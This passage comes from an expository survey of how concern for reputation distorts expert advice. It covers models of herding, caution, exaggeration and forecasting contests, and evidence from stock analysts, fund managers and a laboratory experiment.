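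In this equilibrium she withholds every project with a chance of success between 50% and 59%. These make up about 37% of all worthwhile projects. They are also the weakest ones, and account for only about 13% of the total value that the organisation could have gained. The size of her stake matters a lot. Lukyanov and colleagues use a stake of 0.4γ in their own illustration, which lowers the required confidence to 52.5%. The advisor then withholds about 10% of worthwhile projects, worth 1% of the total value. (Their proof that only one equilibrium has both kinds of advice requires a stake above 0.3γ with these numbers, so the smaller stake may allow others.)

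An outsider could easily mistake the advisor's behaviour for a dislike of risk, but she has no such dislike in the model. The bias toward safe advice can reverse if she knows her own ability. A later section covers remedies studied with the model, such as payment after failure.

### When advice decides whether anyone learns the truth

An audience often decides for itself whether to act on advice. A film critic who pans an unknown director's film may persuade readers to stay away, so they never find out whether they would have liked it. A referee who recommends rejecting a paper can keep it obscure, and then nobody questions the referee's judgment. Both examples come from *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara and Dupuis, 2019). In the simplest version of its model, the audience acts if it thinks the good state is likely enough after hearing the expert, and it learns the state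 only if it acts.

The effect appears in the two-signal model from the previous section. The officer again has a reputation of 0.5 and reads deals correctly 70% of the time on average. The committee is now considering a less popular deal, with a 45% chance of being good. The deal would earn $10 million if it is good and lose $10 million if it is bad, so the committee will buy if it thinks the chance of a good deal is above 50%. The officer receives a good signal, which raises her estimate of that chance to 66%.

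If the committee would find out whether the deal was good even without buying, the advisor would expect a reputation of 0.49 from saying "good" and 0.42 from saying "bad", so she would honestly say "good". But suppose the committee finds out only if it buys. If she says "bad" and the committee believes her, it does not buy and has to judge her without an outcome. Because her report agrees with what people already thought, the committee considers it 74% likely that she was right, and her reputation rises to 0.51. This is higher than the 0.49 she expects from saying "good", so she does better to say "bad" about a deal she thinks will probably succeed.

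The committee understands this incentive, so it learns nothing from her report. It relies on the prior of 45% and turns the deal down. If it could trust her report, it would buy after a good signal, which she receives 48% of the time, and earn about $3.1 million on average from each purchase. Losing her information costs the fund $1.5 million per deal considered.

When the committee always learned the state, the officer could report honestly for any prior from 0.3 to 0.7. When her report determines whether the committee learns the state, the range shrinks to 0.5 to 0.7. The upper limit doesn't change, so hiding the outcome would not have helped her speak up against the popular deal in the earlier example. There the committee lowers her reputation as soon as she dissents, and she cannot recover it without an outcome. Unseen outcomes make caution attractive mainly when people already expect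 it. Camara and Dupuis describe the result as a barrier to entry for new products, because experts cannot credibly recommend products that the public doubts.

In the same model, being more trusted can prevent an expert from credibly recommending an action. Suppose the prior is again 45%, but the audience will act if its belief is above 25%. An unfavourable report from an expert with an average accuracy of 60% lowers the audience's belief to 35%. The audience still acts and learns the truth, so this expert will be judged whatever she reports, and she reports honestly. An unfavourable report from an expert with an average accuracy of 80% lowers the belief to 17%. The audience would then do nothing, so she could avoid judgment by reporting unfavourably, and she can no longer credibly recommend the action. Camara and Dupuis call this the guru effect. In the simple version of the model, the effect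 requires both the prior and the audience's threshold to be below 50%.

Adding a second expert can make honest reporting easier or harder. It makes honesty easier if a lone expert's unfavourable report would stop the audience from acting, but a favourable report from the second expert would be enough to make it go ahead. An expert with good news expects her rival to have good news too, so she is less confident that a false unfavourable report would stay hidden. A second expert makes honesty harder if one unfavourable report would not stop the audience but two would, because the experts together can then prevent the outcome from being seen.

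### Do advisors with high reputations play safer?

The guru effect depends on how strongly the audience reacts to an expert. Lukyanov and Vlasova offer a different argument for why senior advisors might give safe advice. In their model, the organisation always follows safe advice, and follows risky advice with a probability that rises with the advisor's reputation. If it doesn't follow risky advice, nobody sees an outcome and the advisor's reputation stays the same.

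Suppose the advisor cares only about reputation. She compares what she would gain from a success with what she would lose from a failure, and recommends the risky action if her confidence is at least

loss / (gain + loss).

In the worked example, a success raises her reputation by 0.06 and a failure lowers it by 0.10, so she requires a 62.5% chance of success. A bonus for success would add to the gain and lower the chance she requires.

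Lukyanov and Vlasova then assume that as an advisor's reputation rises, the loss from a failure grows relative to the gain from a success. Under this assumption, advisors with higher reputations need more confidence to recommend a risky action. They should therefore make risky recommendations less often than junior advisors do, and those recommendations should succeed more often.

The conclusion that senior advisors give safer advice depends almost entirely on this assumption. According to the paper, organisations also act on senior advisors' recommendations more often, which makes their failures more visible. But this makes their successes more visible in the same proportion, and the probability that an organisation follows the advice cancels out in the proof. In the paper's example where successes become more impressive as reputation rises, senior advisors take more risks.

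Another difficulty is that the proof treats the gain and loss as fixed for a given reputation, even as the advisor changes her cutoff. In the worked example, 0.06 and 0.10 are the correct changes only if she recommends everything above 50%. Once the evaluator realises that she requires 62.5%, her reputation will be 0.58 after a success and 0.32 after a failure, and she will require 69%. If her payoff is proportional to reputation and she has no bonus or other stake, this continues until she recommends nothing, as in Holmström's unravelling. The formula therefore describes how an advisor responds to an evaluator with given beliefs, but does not by itself establish an equilibrium.

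A stake in the project stops the unravelling and changes the prediction about senior advisors. With abilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and a stake of 0.1γ, the model by Lukyanov and colleagues has an equilibrium in which an advisor with a reputation of 0.5 withholds 37% of worthwhile projects, compared with 16% at a reputation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.1. The wedge contains the factor ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is her reputation, and this factor is largest when people are most uncertain about her ability. One failure does little to change a firm opinion, so a well-established advisor can take more risk. Theory therefore gives no general reason to expect senior advisors to be the most cautious, unless they have something more to lose, such as a position that they keep only while their reputation stays very high.

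### Blanket rules and conditional advice

Advisors can also protect themselves by leaving out detail. A doctor might recommend a treatment to every patient, or only to those with a particular symptom. The conditional advice is more useful if the doctor has identified the right symptom, but its results also show whether she identified it correctly. Davies models this choice in *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022), which was motivated by public health advice early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

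Suppose an action is good half the time. An expert can recommend it to everyone or say under what condition to take it. A competent expert's condition predicts whether the action is good, while an incompetent expert's does not. The expert does not know which kind he is. Blanket advice is right half the time for both kinds, so observers can't tell them apart by its outcome, and his reputation stays the same.

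Suppose an advisor's reputation, meaning the probability an evaluator assigns to his being competent, is 0.25. Conditional advice from a competent expert leads to the right decision 90% of the time, while his will do so 60% of the time, given the uncertainty about his competence. His reputation rises to about 0.38 if the advice works and falls to about 0.06 if it doesn't, so on average it stays at 0.25. If the value he places on reputation is proportional to its level, he gives the conditional advice because it is more accurate and doesn't lower his expected reputation. His career interests don't conflict with giving accurate advice here because he has no private view of how good his condition is, and so expects the same average result as the evaluator.

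The expert prefers the blanket rule only if the risk itself bothers him, which happens when each further gain in reputation is worth less to him than the last. In one of Davies's examples, the value of reputation is proportional to its square root. With the numbers above, the expert gives blanket advice once he values a perfect reputation more than about three times as much as one correct decision. That weight is not extreme if his reputation determines whether he will advise on many later decisions.

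Job security can have a stronger effect. Suppose he keeps his job as long as his reputation stays at or above its current level of 0.25. Blanket advice guarantees that he keeps it, while conditional advice gives him a 60% chance. He then gives blanket advice if the job is worth more to him than a quarter of one correct decision. Davies notes that an employer could get the better advice by guaranteeing his job or by making clear that she won't rehire him in any case, since his reputation would then have no effect on whether he keeps the job.

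### Failures that are easy to excuse

A failure hurts an advisor's reputation less when something other than a lack of talent could explain it, so advisors have reason to prefer projects whose failure would have another plausible explanation. The simplest is bad luck. In Holmström's companion example, suppose a manager with a reputation of 0.5 (a 50% chance of being talented) can choose between two projects with the same payoffs, each with a 60% chance of success. In the first, talented managers succeed 90% of the time and untalented ones 30%, so his reputation rises to 0.75 if he succeeds and falls to 0.13 if he fails. In the second, the success rates are 65% and 55%, so his reputation rises only to 0.54 or falls to 0.44. The firm earns the same on average from both, but a risk-averse manager prefers the second project because talent has little effect on its outcome.

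Poor execution by someone else has the same effect. In *Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025), an expert certifies a project and a client carries it out. The project succeeds only if it is good and the client works hard enough. Suppose the expert's reputation is 0.5, and her assessments are right 90% of the time if her ability is high and 60% if it is low. If the client's effort gives a good project only a 20% chance of succeeding, a failure lowers her reputation to 0.48, since the client probably caused it. If the client's effort gives a good project a 90% chance, a failure lowers her reputation to 0.29. A success raises it to 0.60 in both cases.

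Making advice easier to carry out can reduce its supply. If effort becomes easier, clients work harder and projects become more valuable, but the expert can no longer blame failure on a client's lack of effort. In some of the paper's cases, she then withholds her certificates permanently. This requires her to be risk-averse about her future income, because the client can verify her certificate, so there is no gap between her average and marginal projects. Cutting the fixed cost of starting a project never has this effect, since it doesn't change how hard the client works.

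Following convention can also excuse a failure, as it does for Scharfstein and Stein's managers when they fail together. It protects the officer who says "bad" about a deal with a 45% prior even more directly, because there is no outcome to check her advice against, and people take her agreement with the common view as a sign that she was right.

To blame an advisor, people also need some idea of what the advisor should have done. Davies assumes that people who receive advice don't know which conditions might matter, so if blanket advice turns out badly, they cannot point to a symptom the expert should have mentioned. He adds that this excuse weakened during the pandemic as people began to share information about how vaccinations had turned out.

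A known conflict of interest can also serve as an excuse. In *Anonymous Accountability*, Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026) study panels whose members each lean towards one conclusion, perhaps because an industry funds their work. Reporting evidence against her leaning harms a member privately but gains her some reputation, because the evidence is probably right. If the public knows which way she leans, it expects a report that fits her leaning and holds it against her less when it proves wrong. In large panels whose members almost always follow their leanings, her reputational gain from reporting the contrary evidence is then only a quarter of what it would be if leanings were secret. Publishing only the number of members who lean each way avoids this problem and makes the gain slightly larger than under secrecy.

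## When reputation makes advisors bolder

The models of caution so far assume that advisors know no more about their own ability than the evaluator does. That assumption fits beginners better than experienced surgeons or trial lawyers. When advisors do know more, concern for reputation can make them too bold. Advisors can also become too bold when there is a prize for being the best or when only a striking success will save their jobs.

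### When playing safe looks weak

As in Holmström's example, the manager in Chen's *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking* (2015) chooses between a safe project and a risky one, and only he can see how promising the risky one is. Unlike Holmström's manager, he also knows how talented he is. Chen's other examples are an attorney deciding whether to settle or go to trial, and a doctor choosing between a drug and surgery.

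Suppose each project has a quality q, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An untalented manager succeeds with probability q and a talented one with probability √q, so a project that gives an untalented manager a 25% chance gives a talented one 50%. Gains and losses are equal, so the firm wants a manager to invest whenever his own chance exceeds 50%. Talented managers pass this test 75% of the time and untalented ones 50%. If half of all managers are talented and everyone follows the firm's rule, a manager's reputation becomes

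- 0.61 after a success
- 0.57 after a failure
- 0.33 if he plays safe.

A manager who invests and fails has a better reputation than one who never invested. Declining to invest left a manager's reputation unchanged in Holmström's example, but here it lowers it, because untalented managers decline more often.

A manager whose project has a little less than a 50% chance of success therefore gains reputation by investing, whether the project succeeds or fails. A stake in the project restrains him, but perhaps not by much. Suppose he gains from a success, and loses from a failure, as much as raising his reputation from 0 to 1 would be worth. In equilibrium, he still invests whenever the chance of success exceeds about 35%.

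Chen proves that such a manager always overinvests if a higher chance of success always means that he is more likely to be talented. Any chance above the cutoff is then stronger evidence of talent than any chance below it. A failure suggests that his chance was one of the lower ones above the cutoff, but it still leaves him with a better reputation than the safe project does. Even a very risk-averse manager therefore overinvests. The condition could fail if talent rescued poor projects but added nothing to good ones.

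When managers know their own talent, proof of a project's quality doesn't solve the problem either, though it does when they don't, as in Holmström's companion example. If everyone can see that q is 0.4, a talented manager should invest and an untalented one should not, so the untalented manager has a reason to invest to pass for talented.

Fund managers can face similar pressure to trade. *On the Failures of Bonus Plans* (2015) summarises a model by Dasgupta and Prat in which only skilled managers trade when careers are not at stake. With career concerns, unskilled managers may also trade and take unnecessary risks to stand out.

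### Why a bold forecast suggests good evidence

The economist whose analysis pointed to 4% growth, while the public expected 2%, wanted to shade her honest estimate of 3% down to 2.5%. She did not know how accurate her analyses tended to be. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that an economist who knows her accuracy wants instead to exaggerate how far her estimate is from the public's, if the evaluator takes her forecast as an honest best estimate.

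Suppose the public's 2% has a standard error of one percentage point. An able economist's analysis has a standard error of half a point, and a weaker economist's has a standard error of two points. If both are honest, the able economist moves 80% of the way from 2% to the figure in her analysis, and the weaker one moves only 20% of the way to the figure in his. The able economist's forecast is therefore bolder on average. It is more than a point away from 2% about 26% of the time, compared with about 2.5% of the time for the weaker economist's.

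Once the growth figure is known, the evaluator judges the forecaster's ability by how far her forecast was from 2% and how far growth was from her forecast. Exaggerating slightly always makes her look better on the first measure. It hardly affects the second on average, because growth is equally likely to fall on either side of her honest estimate. She therefore wants to move her forecast a little further from 2%. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove this for normal distributions.

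The result depends on what the evaluator thinks the forecast means. If the evaluator takes it as the raw figure from the economist's analysis, she still wants to shade it towards 2%, though abler economists generally want to do so less. An evaluator who expects exaggeration will allow for it, but the economist can still credibly say whether her analysis came out above or below the public's expectation of 2%. An economist who says "above" then seems to overstate her evidence if her analysis was barely above 2%, and to understate it if her analysis was far above.

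In *Herding over the career*, Avery and Chevalier (1999) find that managers herd if they have no private information about their ability. If they have enough of it, they anti-herd, meaning they move further from the prevailing view than their evidence warrants. If people learn about their ability through experience, they should start out cautious and become bold as they get older.

### Impetuous at first, stubborn later

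In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, Prendergast and Stole (1996) predict the opposite. In their model, a manager makes a series of investment decisions on one project and wants to look like a fast learner. At first he exaggerates his own information, but eventually he becomes unwilling to change his investments when new information arrives.

The two economists can illustrate why. Suppose each receives a series of independent analyses, all as accurate as her first, and honestly revises her forecast after each one. The typical size of each move, in percentage points, is:

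| | Able economist | Weaker economist |
|---|---|---|
| First move away from 2% | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Second move | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Third move | 0.18 | 0.31 |

An able economist learns most of what she needs from her first analysis, so she has little to correct later. A large first move therefore suggests ability, while a large later move suggests that her earlier analyses were poor. As a result, an economist who wants to look able overreacts to her first analysis and underreacts to later ones.

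The two predictions about age come from different assumptions. Avery and Chevalier's prediction depends on how much managers know about their own ability. In Prendergast and Stole's model, the manager knows his ability from the start, and observers judge him by his decisions without ever learning the state. He becomes stubborn because of his earlier decisions on the same project, so a new project might make him impetuous again.

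### Dissent as a sign of ability

In the binary cheap-talk model, the investment officer could not credibly oppose a deal with an 80% chance of being good. That changes if she knows whether she reads deals correctly 80% or 60% of the time, while the committee still considers the two equally likely. In the most informative equilibrium, officers with a good signal say "good" and able officers with a bad signal say "bad". Less able officers with a bad signal say "bad" about 76% of the time. The officer's reputation then becomes:

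| | She says "good" | She says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Her report proves right | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Her report proves wrong | 0.27 | 0.40 |

This reverses Keynes's remark, because failing alone now hurts an officer less than failing with everyone else. Only less able officers ever hide a bad signal, so the committee thinks better of an officer who dissented than of one who agreed and had the same result. A less able officer with a bad signal usually speaks against the deal, even though she still thinks it is 73% likely to be good.

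The fund still benefits. A "bad" report lowers the committee's estimate from 80% to 62%, below the 67% it needs, so the committee turns down a purchase that would lose money on average. In another version of the model with known ability, Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that advisors can convey some information however strongly people favour one state.

An audience can be right to trust a dissenter. In an example that Bikhchandani and colleagues draw from work by Callander and Hörner, two tourists with very little information choose a restaurant, and then a local who knows the food turns it down. The next diner does best to follow the local. Even if she isn't sure that he is a local, his willingness to go against two earlier choices suggests that he knows something.

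In Gilat Levy's *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (2004), decision-makers who care about their reputations try to exploit this inference, and so contradict public information too often, whether it is the prior or someone else's recommendation. Some don't ask for advice at all, even when it would improve their decisions, because following it would do little to show that they could have decided well without it.

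### Prizes for being best

Competition gives forecasters another reason to be bold, even if they know no more than anyone else about their own ability. Suppose a newcomer enters a contest against a favourite who has said that the popular deal has an 80% chance of being good. The forecaster with the better Brier score wins, and the favourite keeps the title if they tie. The newcomer also believes 80%, but she cannot win if she says so. If she says 81% instead, she wins if the deal is good, which she believes is 80% likely, and her expected Brier penalty rises only from 0.1600 to 0.1601.

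With more contestants, the forecasts can become extreme. Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event has an 80% chance of happening, and those with the best score will share one prize. In one equilibrium, eight say 100% and two say 0%. Each expects a tenth of the prize, and none can do better by switching. A forecaster who honestly said 80% would never win, because someone else would always have a perfect score.

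In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004) study a contest among many forecasters with private information, in which the one closest to the outcome wins. A forecaster's expected prize is the probability that her forecast is exactly right, divided by the density of rivals who would also be right in that case, so she gains by being right where few others are. If she moves her forecast slightly from her honest estimate, away from the public's expectation, she barely lowers her probability of being right but gets further from the rivals crowded near that expectation.

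If the public's information has precision ν and each private signal has precision τ, an honest forecaster gives her signal a weight of τ/(τ + ν). In the contest's equilibrium she gives it

(√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν.

When the two precisions are equal, the weight she puts on her own analysis rises from 0.5 to about 0.62, so the economist with the 4% analysis would forecast 3.24% instead of 3%. Her average squared error would be about 6% higher than if she were honest. But a reader who understands the contest can work backwards from 3.24% to 4%, so the exaggeration, unlike reputational cheap talk, need not destroy information.

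Real contestants reason similarly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 contest, who divided the probability of being accurate by the "local density of competitors with similar predictions". *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) quotes another competitor, who modelled what rivals were likely to submit and optimised his own entry against it. Such strategies divert effort from predicting the event to predicting rivals.

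More questions would help if their outcomes were independent, because luck would tend to average out. Paleka and colleagues show why they may not help when the outcomes share a cause. In their example, a hidden fair coin determines whether every toss in a series has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. Before any toss, the honest forecast for each is 50%. Two rivals forecast differently, one always saying two-thirds and the other one-third. The organisers use the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule that takes the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The honest forecaster averages −0.69 per toss. A rival averages −0.64 if her forecast matches the true chance and −0.87 if it doesn't, so her expected score is −0.75, which is worse than the honest forecaster's. But one rival's forecast always matches the true chance, and over 100 tosses the honest forecaster finishes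 first only about 4% of the time.

Elections and pandemics can serve as the hidden coin. Someone forecasting American policy for 2025 from September 2024 could have assumed one election result and answered every question accordingly. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty if forecasters want the highest expected score, but a leaderboard can make them want the best chance of first place. Even without deliberate gambling, if developers enter many models with different biases, the model whose overconfidence happens to fit events can finish first with a score that exaggerates its skill. Paleka and colleagues were unsure whether the language models of 2025 made such bets, because the models' forecasts were often inconsistent with one another.

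Leading experts can also have a reason to differ from their rivals. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2025), in *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage*, study experts who measure their worth against each other's. A stronger expert may give different advice from a weaker one to keep her lead by making the comparison less informative. If she is far enough ahead, she may contradict both her own evidence and the other expert's advice every time.

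### When only a large gain will do

An expert who will keep his job as long as his reputation doesn't fall has a reason to play safe, but one who will lose his job unless his reputation rises can't keep it by playing safe. Suppose a manager doesn't know his talent, has a reputation of 0.5 and needs 0.6 to stay. One project succeeds 65% of the time for talented managers and 55% for others, so even a success would raise his reputation only to 0.54. The other succeeds 60% of the time for talented managers and 20% for others. It will probably fail, but he chooses it because a success would raise his reputation to 0.75.

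*Managerial Career Concerns and Risk Management* (2008) finds this pattern in a model of managers who can speculate or hedge (reduce the firm's exposure to risk). Managers with low initial reputations are more likely to speculate early in their careers, when they have the most future income to lose. Highly reputable managers do neither at first, but may hedge after poor early results.

Rewards for success can have a similar effect, but they may need to be very large. The officer in the earlier example would have a reputation of 0.56 after a success, 0.40 after a failure and 0.50 after safe advice. At the organisation's preferred cutoff, her risky advice has an even chance of success. If the value of a reputation were proportional to its square, she would still prefer safe advice, which would be worth 0.250, compared with 0.237 for risky advice. She would prefer risky advice if the value rose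 with the fifth power, as it might in a profession where only a few stars are well paid.

If anyone whose reputation reached 0.55 were promoted, the advisor would be tempted to give risky advice much sooner, because it would give her an even chance of promotion, while safe advice would give her none. But if the evaluator knew that she recommended projects with less than a 45% chance of success, a success would no longer raise her reputation to 0.55.

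Direct rewards and penalties also affect whether people herd. Yoon (2007), in *Effects of Asymmetric Payoffs and Information Cost in Sequential Information Revelation Games*, finds that people imitate others when the penalty for being wrong outweighs the reward for being right. When the reward is larger and information is free, people with relatively poor information anti-herd.

Several of these conditions can apply to the same advisor, and they do not all push in the same direction.

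| Condition | Direction of the distortion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The advisor knows her ability and can choose a safe or a risky project | Too much risk | Playing safe suggests low ability |
| She knows her ability, and the evaluator takes her forecast as an honest estimate | Away from the expected value | Better evidence justifies bolder estimates |
| Observers see repeated decisions on one project but never the state | Overreaction, then underreaction | Large late changes suggest poor early information |
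| She knows her ability and can contradict a public view | Too much dissent | A correct dissent earns more credit than a correct agreement |
| Only the best forecast wins | Away from rivals | Fewer people share the prize |
| A ranking uses questions with a common cause | One bet across many answers | A lucky guess improves many scores at once |
| She will lose her job unless her reputation rises | Gambling | Safe advice guarantees dismissal |
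| Rewards for success are much larger than penalties for failure | Bolder advice | She has more to gain than to lose |
| Penalties for failure are larger than rewards for success | Imitation | She has more to lose than to gain |

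## Evidence from analysts, managers and laboratory experiments

In theory, advisors copy under some conditions and exaggerate under others, so only evidence can show which is more common among real advisors. The clearest evidence comes from laboratory experiments, where the experimenters know what each advisor privately saw.

### A laboratory test with coloured balls

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, ran the first laboratory test of reputational cheap talk with a single advisor. Each ball had a hidden core, which represented the state, and a shell, which represented the signal. Each was blue or orange. The ball came from one of two equally likely urns. In the informative urn, every shell matched its core. In the other, half the shells were blue whatever the colour of the core.

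One participant, the reporter, learned the colour of the ball's shell and reported a colour. Another, the evaluator, saw the report and the colour of the core, then estimated the probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. The reporter's pay rose with this estimate, and the evaluator's pay depended on its accuracy. The 94 participants played 64 rounds and were randomly paired again for each one.

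Average ability in this set-up is 0.5, so honest reporting is possible for priors from 0.25 to 0.75. The researchers used one prior inside this range, with 60% of the cores blue in some rounds, and one outside it, with 80% blue in others. A reporter who saw an orange shell should have put the probability of an orange core at 67% in the first case and 43% in the second. Before each draw, reporters had to decide whether they would report an orange shell honestly or call it blue. They could not misreport a blue shell.

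Once they had experience with the game, reporters chose honesty 49% of the time with the 60% prior and 37% of the time with the 80% prior. The difference is statistically significant and in the direction the theory predicts. About 15% of reporters mostly told the truth with the 60% prior and mostly hid orange shells with the 80% prior. Another 41% mostly hid them in both cases. Both patterns fit the theory, because hiding orange shells is an equilibrium even with the 60% prior. The 30% who were mostly honest in both cases do not fit it, because honesty is not an equilibrium with the 80% prior.

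In a 2019 version of the paper, Meloso and colleagues pick out two results that standard theory does not predict. One is that about a third of reports were honest even when honesty reduced the reporter's expected pay. Some people may simply dislike lying. The other is that evaluators misjudged the reporters, as their average estimates show:

| | "Blue" proves right | "Blue" proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
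| 60% prior, evaluators' estimate | 54% | 35% |
| 60% prior, correct estimate | 57% | 40% |
| 80% prior, evaluators' estimate | 56% | 30% |
| 80% prior, correct estimate | 55% | 44% |

The correct estimates take account of how often reporters were actually honest. More reporters hid orange shells with the 80% prior than with the 60% prior, so a wrong "blue" report was weaker evidence of a bad urn. Evaluators should have been more forgiving with the 80% prior, but they were harsher. Their estimates imply that they thought reporters were honest 51% of the time with the 80% prior and 43% with the 60% prior, when reporters were actually more honest with the 60% prior. Evaluators seem to have mistaken accuracy for honesty, since a "blue" report is usually right when most cores are blue, whether or not the reporter saw a blue shell.

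These mistakes reduced the gain from lying. With the 80% prior, correct evaluators would have given a reporter who hid an orange shell an expected estimate about 22 percentage points higher than one who reported it honestly. The actual evaluators gave her only 10 points more, partly because they punished a wrong "blue" heavily. Some were also too lenient towards a wrong "orange", which can only come from the uninformative urn.

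With the 60% prior, honesty earned only about 2 points more than lying, so reporters had little reason to learn it. To test whether the evaluators' distrust was responsible, the researchers had 47 other people report to computers that treated every report as honest. Honesty then earned 22 points more than lying with the 60% prior, and reporters chose it about two-thirds of the time. With the 80% prior, lying still earned more, and reporters behaved as they had with human evaluators. A further 48 people reported to computers that started with no firm assumption and learned from experience. They were no more honest than people who faced human evaluators.

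In most experiments on advice, the advisor cares about what the listener decides, and people typically reveal more than the theory predicts. In this experiment, reporters often revealed less than they could have. But the design overstates conformity, because the only possible lie was to report the expected colour. A careless reporter would look like a conformist, and nobody could exaggerate. The 12-point difference in misreporting between the two priors is therefore better evidence for the theory than the high overall rate.

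### Who pays for a bold forecast

Economists have studied stock analysts more than any other advisors. Analysts forecast companies' earnings, the companies later announce the actual figures, and databases record both. Researchers treat the average of current forecasts, called the consensus, as the prevailing view.

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, compared analysts' forecasts with their later careers. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for inaccurate forecasts. Among equally accurate analysts, inexperienced ones were also more likely to lose their jobs for straying from the consensus. They strayed less than experienced analysts, as this incentive would suggest. The study counts analysts as having lost their jobs when they disappear from the forecast database, although some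 of them left for better jobs.

The two-signal model with independent errors does not predict the penalty for boldness, because in that model boldness should not matter once accuracy is known. An extra penalty fits better with Scharfstein and Stein's account of shared blame and with Keynes's remark about failing conventionally.

But employers may care about more than accuracy. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious brokerage, but that among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus had better career outcomes. When analysts covered shares that their own firm had helped to sell, their job changes depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. An analyst who copies an optimistic colleague might therefore be serving her employer's sales business rather than her reputation for skill.

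Fund managers show a similar pattern. In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, Chevalier and Ellison (1999) found that younger managers were more likely than older ones to lose their jobs after poor returns. They also held more conventional portfolios and took less of the risk that comes from departing from the market. In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont (2002) found that economists' published forecasts became more extreme as the economists grew older and better established. The forecasts also became less accurate, so it is hard to argue that experience had simply given the economists better evidence.

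These results favour Avery and Chevalier's prediction that people become bolder with age over Prendergast and Stole's prediction that they start bold and become stubborn. The evidence from analysts is mixed. In a 1998 draft, Hong and colleagues reported that older analysts strayed further from the consensus and forecast earlier, but also revised their forecasts less, which resembles stubbornness. Experienced analysts are also the ones who kept their jobs. If employers dismiss weak analysts who make bold forecasts, the remaining bold forecasters will tend to be older and better, even if no analyst changes her behaviour with age.

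Skill is itself related to how boldly analysts forecast. In *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, Clement and Tse (2005) call a forecast bold if it is above both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast, or below both. Analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had been accurate before, were experienced or worked at large brokerages, and less likely if they followed many industries.

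Jiang and Verardo (2018) found that mutual funds that followed other institutions' trades earned over 2% a year less than funds that traded against them, according to Alpha Architect's summary, *Does Herding Behavior Reveal Skill?* (2019). The funds that traded against the crowd also chose better among stocks that institutions traded little, so their advantage did not come only from avoiding crowded trades. The gap was larger among managers with stronger career concerns. This fits the idea that weak managers copy others to protect themselves while able managers don't need to, and it suggests that investors would often be right to trust managers who trade against the crowd.

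### Telling copying from shared information

Forecasts can cluster without anyone copying. Ten analysts who read the same company report will probably make similar forecasts. They may also sensibly learn from one another, which is called statistical herding. A simple measure of how close forecasts are to the consensus would count both as conformity.

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, avoid the problem with a test that compares each forecast with the outcome as well as with the consensus. Suppose the consensus for a company's earnings is $2.00 a share, and an analyst's best estimate, using everything she knows, is $2.20, with actual earnings equally likely to fall above or below that figure. If she reports $2.20, her forecast will be too high half the time, however she reached her estimate and however many other analysts reached the same one.

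If she shades her forecast towards the consensus and reports $2.10, it will be too high less than half the time, whereas an exaggerated forecast of $2.30 will be too high more than half the time. If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 cents, the figures are 31% and 69%.

For a forecast below the consensus, the test asks how often it is too low. Writing F for the forecast, C for the earlier consensus and A for the actual result, the test statistic is

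S = ½ [P(F > A, given F > C) + P(F < A, given F < C)].

S is 0.5 when forecasts are honest, lower when analysts herd, and higher when they anti-herd. Averaging the two probabilities also cancels the effect of surprises that affect everyone. If an unexpected recession cuts earnings, for example, forecasts above the consensus will be too high more often than usual, but forecasts below it will be too low less often than usual. General optimism among analysts cancels in the same way.

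Bernhardt and colleagues used this test and found that American analysts anti-herd, that is, their forecasts overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information. *Do German security analysts herd?* (Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues, 2009) applied the test to German analysts from 1994 to 2005 and found a value of about 0.6, meaning that when analysts departed from the consensus, they went too far about 60% of the time.

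Some of the German results fit a contest in which forecasters want to stand out. Analysts exaggerated more when more of them followed a company. They exaggerated even for Neuer Markt technology companies during the dot-com bubble, when many people believed analysts were just following each other. But unlike the American studies of careers, Naujoks and colleagues found no relation between an analyst's experience and her tendency to herd.

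Clements (2014), in *Do US Macroeconomics Forecasters Exaggerate Their Differences?*, found that American forecasters also exaggerated their differences when predicting growth and inflation, except in the forecasts made closest to the outcome, where they herded.

Different tests can give opposite answers about whether forecasters herd. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, applied several tests to monthly forecasts of nine currencies between 1995 and 2024, with 40 to 50 forecasters for a typical currency. About 77% of forecasters had values of S above 0.5, compared with the roughly half expected by chance. A second test measured whether forecasters who were above the consensus later lowered their forecasts. By that measure, nearly nine in ten were herding, but the share fell to under half when the researchers assumed that forecasters knew only an older consensus.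 The second test can easily give a false sign of herding, because a forecast that is too high by accident will usually come down later, towards the consensus, without any copying.

### Exaggeration without a motive

The Bernhardt test can detect bias in forecasts but not its cause. An analyst who exaggerates her private evidence to stand out will have a value of S above 0.5, but so will an honest analyst who overestimates the quality of her evidence. Companies can also distort the test by adjusting their reported earnings to match analysts' forecasts.

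Overconfidence is a serious rival explanation for the currency results. At horizons of up to six months, at least 95% of individual forecasters would have done better by always predicting no change in the exchange rate. Forecasters with so little useful evidence would overshoot whenever they acted on it, whether or not they cared about their reputations.

Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster Misbehavior*, found that American forecasters of growth and inflation overreact to both private and public information. A wish to differ from rivals explains the overreaction to private information better than the overreaction to public information, since a forecaster with that wish would have reason to play down news her rivals had also seen.

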